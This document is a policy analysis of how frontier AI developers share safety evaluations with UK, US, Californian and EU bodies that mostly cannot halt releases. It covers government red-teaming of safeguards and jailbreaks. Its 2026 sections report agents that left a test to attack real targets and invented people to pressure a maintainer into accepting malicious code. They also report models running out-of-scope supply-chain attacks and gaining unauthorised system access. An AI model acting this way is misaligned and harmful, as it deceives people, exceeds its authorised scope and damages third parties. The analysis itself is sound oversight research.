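# Sharing internal AI safety evaluations with government institutes that cannot suspend deployment

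## What developers share, and what the receiving institutes may not do

Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also test whether the models' safeguards, such as refusal rules and filters, hold against users who try to get past them. Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies that study the same questions from outside. The UK has its AI Security Institute. The US has a testing centre in the Commerce Department, which began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Developers now give these bodies some of their test results and let them try models not yet released to the public.

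Most such bodies cannot stop a release. Suppose a developer's testers find, three weeks before launch, that a new model can carry out most of a network intrusion unaided, or that a known trick still gets past the filter that should block such requests. The developer tells the institute, whose staff reproduce the problem, agree that it is serious and propose a fix. The developer is still free to release the model unchanged on the planned date. In the US, a company that discovers a dangerous capability could legally decline to submit the model to the centre and release it anyway, as The Next Web pointed out in *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*.

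It is unclear whether disclosure on these terms changes what developers do, but older industries offer some evidence. In coal mining, nuclear weapons production, chemical manufacturing, nuclear power and aviation, safety findings have gone to public bodies that could not stop the work or did not use their power to do so.

### Three kinds of sharing

"Sharing safety evaluations with government" covers three practices. A developer may hand over its own results, including the tests it ran, the scores and its reasoning from them. It may give an institute pre-deployment access, which lets the institute's staff run their own tests on a model before release. Or a law may require it to file a summary of its risk assessment with a public office, as California's SB 53 does.

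Reading a developer's test designs and rerunning its tests reveal different problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, discusses part of this difference in its technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which covers outside assessors in general. Someone who reads the test designs can notice that a biology quiz measures general knowledge of microbes rather than the ability to make a weapon, or that a safety claim goes further than the data behind it. But that reader will miss errors in how the developer ran the test, because those show up only when somebody runs it again. Rerunning it requires a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and the Forum concedes that outsiders often have trouble getting these.

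With pre-deployment access, an institute can run its own tests, but the developer still chooses the model version and how many days the testers get. The results also depend on whether the safeguards are on. According to The Next Web, developers frequently send the US centre versions with the safeguards stripped back, so that evaluators can measure what the underlying model can do. That is the right set-up for finding a dangerous capability, but checking whether the finished product's filters would hold takes a separate test, like those the UK and US bodies ran on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025.

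A filed summary gives the recipient the least information of the three, because it contains only the conclusions the developer chose to write down, and the recipient has no access to the model to check them. Its one advantage is that it arrives whether or not the developer wants to cooperate.

The public evidence mostly concerns pre-deployment access, which is what the institutes and companies announce and describe. When the US centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described their purpose in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* as pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research. The Next Web put the centre's total at more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were never released to the public. Little public information exists about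 results that developers hand over, and the filings in California are both new and confidential. Claims that "sharing with government works" therefore usually rest on cases in which government staff had access to the model. Those cases don't show that sending a set of results or a four-page summary works as well.

Even that record should be discounted somewhat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually give outsiders access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Cases in which a company ignored an institute's warning are presumably the least likely to be made public.

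### What developers promise to tell governments

After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will look for catastrophic risks and respond to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% (Anthropic) to 8% (Cohere), with a median of 18%.

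One criterion covers what a company promises to share with its peers and with government. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Anthropic each scored 90% because they made firm commitments about what they would share and with whom. G42 promised to give detailed information to the UAE government. Anthropic promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protection than its "ASL-2 Standard", the lower tier of safeguards in its policy at the time, and to share worrying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities with bodies such as the AI safety institutes. Amazon scored 75% and Google DeepMind 50%. OpenAI scored 10% because it mentioned working with government but did not specify what it would share. Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less.

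Developers score highly here for sharing information. In the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote, neither G42 nor Anthropic promises to wait for a reply or to follow it.

A promise to share information can leave the developer wide discretion, as Google DeepMind's does. In announcing the second version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that "we aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" if three conditions hold. The company must assess that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, its term for a threshold at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The model must pose an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The sharing must also help the development of safe AI. Google DeepMind decides whether these conditions are met and which authorities are appropriate, and it states only an aim to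 share when they are.

"Unmitigated" is probably the most important word in that sentence. A developer that believes in its safeguards considers the risk mitigated, so the condition never applies. Yet an institute could help in exactly those cases where a safeguard looks sound from inside but fails under outside attack. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also says, in its section on assessing risk, that the company "may engage relevant external actors, including governments", where appropriate, to inform its own practices. Here the information flows to Google. Stelling and colleagues gave low marks to companies that treated outsiders only as sources of advice.

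Companies can also weaken their promises. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but by August its text read "we may notify". Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned its 90% score and published a long explanation of its reasons. All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, which matters for any institute that hopes to publish.

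These scores measure documents, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. It clearly does at OpenAI, whose framework suggests that it would share almost nothing, but which had been submitting models to the US centre since 2024, according to The Next Web. xAI signed an agreement with the centre the year after it weakened the text of its framework. The frameworks are therefore a poor guide to which companies share, though a better one to what a company would have to retract publicly if it stopped. Most of the twelve would have to retract very little.

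### Suspension power, and who has it

Suspension power is legal authority to delay, stop or reverse a deployment. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability from the political theorist Mark Bovens, under which an overseer must be able to observe what an actor does, require the actor to justify it before a competent body, and impose consequences if the justification falls short. Rost finds all three in place at the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices before sale and can withdraw its authorisation afterwards. An AI institute without suspension power can observe part of what a developer does and may get a justification if the developer is willing to give one. It cannot impose consequences, and the decision to deploy stays with the company's executives. OpenAI's framework gives its leadership the final say, including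 on whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards.

NIST lists the US centre's functions in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as guidelines, voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations, and joint work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. The list does not include power over releases. The centre used to publish some of its assessments, but the Associated Press reported in November 2026, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that it had stopped.

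| Body | Legal basis | What it receives | Does it publish? | Can it suspend a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute of its own; part of a government department, works by agreement with developers | Pre-deployment access; some details of safeguards | Yes, selected findings | No |
| US centre (CAISSI) | No statute; voluntary agreements that companies can leave at any time | Pre-deployment access, often with safeguards reduced | Formerly; stopped in 2026, according to the Associated Press | No |
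| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53, a state law | Summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use; reports of serious incidents | Not the filings; a yearly anonymised report on incidents, from 2027 | No; the state attorney general can seek fines |
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | Safety frameworks and model risk reports from companies that sign the Code of Practice; documents on request | Not as a rule | Yes, through the European Commission, which can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |

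Unlike the other receiving institutes, the EU AI Office can suspend deployment. California's SB 53 imposes fines, which leave the model on the market and punish something narrower than danger. Stelling and colleagues note that the law sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, and that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A developer that writes "may" throughout its framework makes fewer commitments it could violate.

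American lawmakers have drafted powers to suspend deployment, but none is law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft with a power to block models. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, would go well beyond that year's executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency both the model and their own safety tests before release. The agency would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

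Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) pointed out a gap in the bill, which applies only to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. Lawmakers introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. That breach began in an internal test with an unreleased OpenAI model.

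Authority over releases may not cover a developer's internal use of a model, and company policies often have the same gap. Google's framework makes safeguards against misuse a condition of external deployment only. In California, by contrast, the Office of Emergency Services is told about internal use but cannot halt it.

### Routes that need no suspension power

An institute that cannot suspend a release might still affect the decision in six ways.

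- It can give technical help, by finding a flaw or supplying expertise that the developer lacks, so that the developer repairs the model because it wants to.
- It can refer the finding to an agency that does have power; the US centre already works with more than ten agencies through a taskforce that NIST describes in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.
- It can publish, and leave customers, investors and legislators to react, much as the US government does with crash tests on cars.
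- It can put the developer on notice, which creates a record of what the company knew and may raise its legal liability if harm follows.
- It can warn those at risk, such as the operators of software that a new model is able to break into, so that they protect themselves before the release.
- It can inform decisions about government business, since a state that buys AI systems can refuse to buy from a company that ignores a finding.

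Confidentiality affects these routes differently. An institute bound by it can still give technical help, which may even depend on confidentiality because a developer will show more to a body that keeps quiet. The institute cannot publicize what it finds, and it can issue a warning only if the agreement lets it speak to outsiders. The weakness of the purchasing route is that a government can use it for ends other than safety. The Next Web reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

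## The UK AI Security Institute's tests and what developers changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has no statutory basis and gets its access through voluntary agreements with companies. It announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary too. In return, the companies get help from hard-to-hire specialists in attacking AI systems, who can also draw on the government's knowledge of real attackers.

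### What the institute asks for and what it gives back

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the institute described what it needs for a good test. It wanted the version of the model meant for the public and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and it wanted to switch safeguards on and off and train the model further itself. It also asked for regular meetings with the company's own testers, who would explain how to get the best performance out of the model and share results from their internal evaluations, which the institute said it could use for calibration. The government would therefore receive a developer's internal safety evaluations mainly as an aid to its own testing, and the institute did not propose to review or rule on them.

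AISI and the developers both keep information confidential. AISI gives each company and each pre-release exercise a code name and limits information to named staff. It also wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests. It looks for ways to tell developers enough to act on a finding without revealing its full methods. To save time, its staff design the experiments and draft the report before the model arrives. They aim to report back to the developer before release, but no statute requires the developer to respond.

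It is less clear who decides what the public learns. In late 2024 AISI published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it had carried out jointly with its US counterpart before the models' release. But in September 2025 the companies published the results of the two bodies' safeguard tests. AISI's own statement and the American one, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), each ran to a few paragraphs and referred readers to the companies' websites. In 2026 AISI published its own evaluations of several named models, some of them unflattering. Whether a developer can delay or edit such a report depends on agreements of a kind the public rarely sees, as Brundage and colleagues noted.

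Developers also try to influence how evaluators write their reports. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asked outside evaluators to state exactly which system they tested, how much computing power they used and how they checked that the result was valid. These requests are reasonable, but they also give a company grounds to contest a bad result, since OpenAI warned that a test using too much computing power can overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

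### The 2025 tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

The best evidence that the institute's findings lead to changes comes from two accounts published on the same day, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers attacked the companies' safeguards and reported which attacks succeeded. They tested GPT-5, two of Anthropic's Claude models, and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user.

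| | OpenAI with the UK institute | OpenAI with the US centre | Anthropic with both bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they tested | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Security of ChatGPT Agent | Classifiers that screen for attempts to get round the safeguards, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| What the company shared | Unreleased safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models, internal policy on biological misuse, the written reasoning of its monitoring models | Early access to the product | Safeguard prototypes, models with and without protection, design documents, known weaknesses, live classifier scores |
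| Weaknesses reported | More than a dozen detailed reports | Two | "A range"; no count |
| Speed | No repair times given; meetings about once a week | Both fixed within one business day | No repair times given; daily contact in critical phases |
| What changed | Product fixes, stricter enforcement, retrained classifiers | Repair of both flaws | Patches, better detection, one redesign of the safeguards |

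The American testers at first thought the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections would block an attack. They later developed an attack that got past those protections about half the time. According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could, under certain circumstances, have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. Neither OpenAI's own staff nor anyone else who had tested the product had found this. OpenAI fixed the flaws in one day, the fastest response on record in any of these cases. But the US team had tested a version that was already on sale, so no launch depended on the results.

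The UK institute's testing ran in rounds from May 2025. Institute staff probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the staff tested it again. OpenAI used earlier results to build special configurations for later rounds. It also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts, which would have kept locking the testers out. OpenAI reports that by the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Testers could still find a general method of defeating them, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

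Anthropic made the most fundamental change. After government testers found a method that worked across many kinds of harmful request, Anthropic decided that blocking it would not be enough and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. A redesign takes engineering time and delays other work, so it is better evidence of the testers' influence than a patch. Anthropic had also given the testers its own list of documented vulnerabilities, so they could start from what the company already knew.

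The companies wrote this record and chose the examples, which is one reason for caution. OpenAI says it triaged the dozen or more UK reports and that "some" led to each type of fix, so it is unclear whether every report led to one. OpenAI also points out that some of the weaknesses were much easier to find with the institute's privileged access, so fixing them may have prevented less harm than one might assume from the number of reports. Anthropic says testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, so the British government is only partly right to claim, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that such cooperation fixes vulnerabilities before AI systems are widely used.

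The companies wanted to fix the flaws the UK institute found. A flaw in a filter embarrasses the developer and doesn't help the customers it wants, and the developer can fix it without giving up a launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August while the UK testing continued, and it described the work as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one launch. The tests are good evidence that an institute without the power to suspend deployment can get flaws fixed, but they provide no example of a company holding back a product because of the institute's concerns.

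### The 2026 tests of Mythos, Sol and Astra

Much of the institute's published work in 2026 concerned what models could do and how they behaved. A developer's response to this work is harder to trace, since a capability finding leaves nothing to patch. In the spring the institute tested GPT-5.5 on 95 hacking tasks, and the model passed 71.4% of those at expert level, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in two of ten attempts. A developer can respond to such a result by restricting who uses the model or strengthening the filters around it, but it would have reasons to do both anyway.

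The institute also tested GPT-5.5's filters. Its experts found one method that got forbidden answers to all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. In its playbook, OpenAI used this as a lesson in designing safeguard tests but did not say whether it had fixed the weakness.

In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them open internet access and turning off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents left the exercise in ten of the runs and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions the institute counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer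 refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. These rates are weak evidence of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The institute had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

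The AISI report lists what the institute changed in its own practice, including tighter network controls, live monitoring and better checks that each task is solvable. It does not mention Anthropic or OpenAI changing anything or rescheduling a release, only that the institute was investigating further with both companies. Much of the criticism was aimed at the institute. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that it had run the agents without restricting their network access. Given the open access and the missing filters, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". His objection is a valid criticism of the test but a weaker defence of the models, because nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

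In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It introduced these changes by citing three incidents it had itself disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic was therefore already facing the same problem when the institute's finding arrived. The finding may have added pressure, but the pause would probably have happened without it.

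OpenAI's case looks similar. On 7 August, while its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was still in development, the company disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its risk policy. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes that conclusion to internal evaluations over the previous few days and to expert assessments. The company then encrypted copies of the model, monitored all internal use in which the model could operate tools, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model on 3 September, attributes these controls to the Hugging Face break-in and to the company's own judgement of Astra's abilities. So the largest visible changes followed from the company's own evidence, under a policy it had written.

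The institute (AISI) tested Astra before release and published its findings on 28 September. The test was fully simulated, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and nobody asked the model to attack anything outside its assigned task. Astra still completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by corrupting software they trust and install.

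OpenAI had announced at launch that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning more inclined to do what its developer intends and stay within its authorised scope. In its own test, the company planted a forbidden shortcut in very hard hacking problems. Sol pursued the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts at its highest effort setting, while Astra never did.

Both results can be correct. OpenAI's test covered two planted services in one type of exercise, and the company warned that a score of zero did not show that Astra would respect every boundary. The institute's figure counts completed attacks, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's greater skill rather than a greater willingness to cross boundaries. But skill and willingness both matter to someone deciding whether to release the model. The institute's test reversed OpenAI's ranking of its own two models, which is the kind of result one would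 hope to get from an independent institute.

It is hard to find any effect of the institute's tests on Astra's release. Astra went on sale 25 days before the institute published its results. OpenAI probably knew them before the launch, since the institute had tested a pre-release version and aims to report back before deployment. After the launch, Gooding wrote in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests had revealed scope violations and gaps in monitoring. OpenAI released Astra with a new system that watches for misaligned behaviour whenever a customer's copy uses tools. This is a sensible response to the institute's findings, but OpenAI describes it as an extension of the system it had built for internal use. On 9 September OpenAI also expanded the system card's caveats about its alignment tests, but it did not mention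 the institute as a reason in its change log.

### How much time the institute gets

A finding can affect a release only if the developer receives it beforehand. In 2024 AISI estimated that its lightest automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report. It estimated another week or two for tests that need experts to develop new lines of attack, and several weeks for the most thorough tests, which can include trials with human volunteers. The institute planned to start with the light tests and go further only if they found something worrying. Testing that finds real danger could therefore take a month or more, while the company is usually trying to release the model.

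Google faced a dispute in 2025 over when it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its leading model. If the institute gets access only after release, it can still find flaws and have them patched, as the US centre did with ChatGPT Agent, but its advice on whether or how to launch comes too late. No law sets a deadline for access, so the developer chooses the date, and outsiders may learn of a late start only when someone complains.

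The institute has considered testing "proxy" models, earlier versions similar enough to the final one for the results to carry over, though in 2024 it called the meaning of "similar enough" an open scientific question. OpenAI favours continuous access, and argues that long collaborations can go deeper than one-off tests before a launch. The 2025 record supports continuous access as a way to find flaws, but it also suits the developer, because ongoing testing doesn't have to finish before a launch.

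### Warning the organisations at risk

In December 2026 the British government used a test result without requiring anything from the developer. The institute had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the target systems in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

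The institute cautioned that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, still warned organisations that the newest models might already be able to break into some British company networks on their own. He told them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to patch weaknesses within hours instead of days, and to take systems off the internet if they could not monitor them.

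This route can protect organisations against models that an agreement with OpenAI would not cover. Haigh expected openly downloadable models to match Astra's abilities during 2027, and nobody can recall those models once they are released. A company that has patched its systems is safer against all of them. But the NCSC's advice was mostly standard, and Help Net Security noted that it largely mirrored what other agencies already recommend. The test gave organisations a new reason to act quickly, but it is too early to know whether they did. GPT-6 Astra had by then been on the market for three months.

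### Should the institute have the power to stop a release?

The institute argues for staying out of regulation mainly because the science of evaluation is immature. In 2024 AISI wrote that evaluations could not yet serve as "certification", a confident assurance that a system is safe. Testers cannot be sure they have found everything a model can do, and a model that fails a task today may succeed next month with better tools. If a public body approved releases on this basis, the government would be endorsing guesses. The institute preferred to be a "constructive partner", and in the 2025 tests Anthropic readily gave it a list of known weaknesses. Anthropic would probably have been less willing to share that list with an agency that could use it to block a launch.

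Critics reply that developers can ignore a partner, because it cannot impose the consequences that Rost counts as part of accountability. After comparing six oversight arrangements, including the UK institute, Rost also suggests, as a hypothesis based on one analyst's ratings, that the ability to correct or halt a system depends largely on how well an institution is designed. If so, Parliament could give the institute that power without waiting for the science. Rost's observation that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour gives the institute some support, because this would undermine a regulator's tests as much as anyone else's.

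The certification argument is weaker than it seems, because declaring a model safe requires confidence that no serious problem remains, whereas ordering a delay requires only one serious problem that somebody has reproduced. The institute can already meet the second requirement. It also accepted in 2024 that some results should have fixed consequences, since it was working on capability thresholds that "should trigger certain actions to mitigate risk", but it did not say who would make a reluctant developer take those actions. When its own exercise went wrong in July 2026, the institute ended the runs within an hour and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models, but Anthropic and OpenAI remained free to decide what to do with their own models.

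## The US testing centre's voluntary agreements and unpublished results

Like its British counterpart, the US centre began by testing models with the developers' consent and publishing some of its findings. By late 2026 it was still testing models, but it no longer published its results, had no permanent director and was informally reporting to the White House. In June 2026 the US government forced a leading model off the market for about 18 days, using a power held by a different part of the Commerce Department. The centre seems to have had little influence on the decision.

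### Agreements with five developers

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, and the institute made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. It kept those agreements, in updated form, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the following year, although many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development. It also kept testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

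The White House became more interested in testing in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the announcement made the administration rethink its hands-off approach. On 5 May the centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow testing before and after release, some of it in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. NIST said the agreements would support "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a clear understanding of what the models can do.

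The announcement soon disappeared from NIST's website. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, White House officials told the centre to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI.

The centre's leadership was also unstable. In April the White House forced out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a 2026 figure of about $15 million, which includes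 half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. It also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff.

It is hard to tell what the centre's 40 or more evaluations changed. The two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 are still the clearest case of its work leading to a fix. Transformer reviewed the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the US centre found. The centre may have reported problems privately, or spent more of its time measuring what the models can do. Its small staff and frequent changes of director would also explain the gap.

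### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Its testing scheme concerns only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not fall under it for that reason. The scheme works as follows:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified set of benchmarks, or standard tests, for advanced cyber capabilities.
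2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order calls these "covered frontier models" but gives no public definition.
3. The government asks the developer of a covered model for access to it, for up to 30 days, before the developer gives it to selected outside organisations.
4. The developer and federal officials choose those organisations, the "trusted partners". They get the model early, partly so that companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.
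5. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses, since the order does not require the government's approval.

The length of the government's access was a main point of dispute. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). By the British institute's estimates, 14 days would be enough for only the lightest tests, and even 30 might be too few for the most thorough.

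Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both writes the standard and applies it, which leaves nobody outside the process to catch a mistake. The public can't catch one either, because the benchmarks are classified. She also notes that the order sets no criteria for trusted partners, so a company that the government leaves out has no way to show that it qualifies, even though early access could help it protect itself.

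The order does not require developers to take part, and it creates no licence or permit for releasing a model. Carahsoft's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* describes it as expressly prohibiting any new requirement of that kind. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave companies a reason to cooperate. He told a House committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict who can get their models if they bypass the order's process (S&P Global, 2026). The bureau had used one of those tools a month earlier.

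### Why the government suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. The US government, the UK institute and private testers, together with Anthropic's own teams, spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a single trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

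At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later attributed it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including several of its older ones, could write the same exploit. If so, the method gave attackers no ability they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government has not published any evidence against it.

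Lutnick formally made the decision, signing off on the letter as Commerce Secretary. Kessler told Congress that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. When members asked who had done the analysis, he said that assessment was the testing centre's job.

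Transformer, by contrast, reports that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision and that the centre was "only peripherally involved". The centre's staff seem to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Fall was briefed on the model's capabilities, but the results apparently had little influence. This account fits better with the evidence Anthropic says it received at the time, a spoken description of one narrow jailbreak.

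#### The export control power and its limits

The government used its power over exports. Federal rules let Kessler's bureau tell a company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but the bureau can send such a letter without their review, and Kessler confirmed that no such review took place. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the action the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

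The law probably does not extend this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter. One concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign national and did not specify a military use. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

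Both raise the question of whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

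The government's best reply is probably that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay counters that engineers can laboriously work back from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument against the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, probably before the courts had settled the matter.

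Even if the power is lawful, it is a clumsy way to stop a dangerous release. It restricts users by nationality, so a developer that could verify nationality might have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, including American attackers. It reaches slightly further than most proposals in one respect, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, which restricted some of the company's internal use.

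#### What Anthropic changed to get its models back

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Commerce's letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic considered the original finding minor, so this is a rare case of the government getting a change that the developer did not think necessary.

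Anthropic also promised to give the government more early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would provide staff and computing power for the tests and notify officials of significant jailbreaks. It was already doing some of this. Under these promises, Anthropic still decides whether to release a model, but it made them knowing that Commerce could send another letter.

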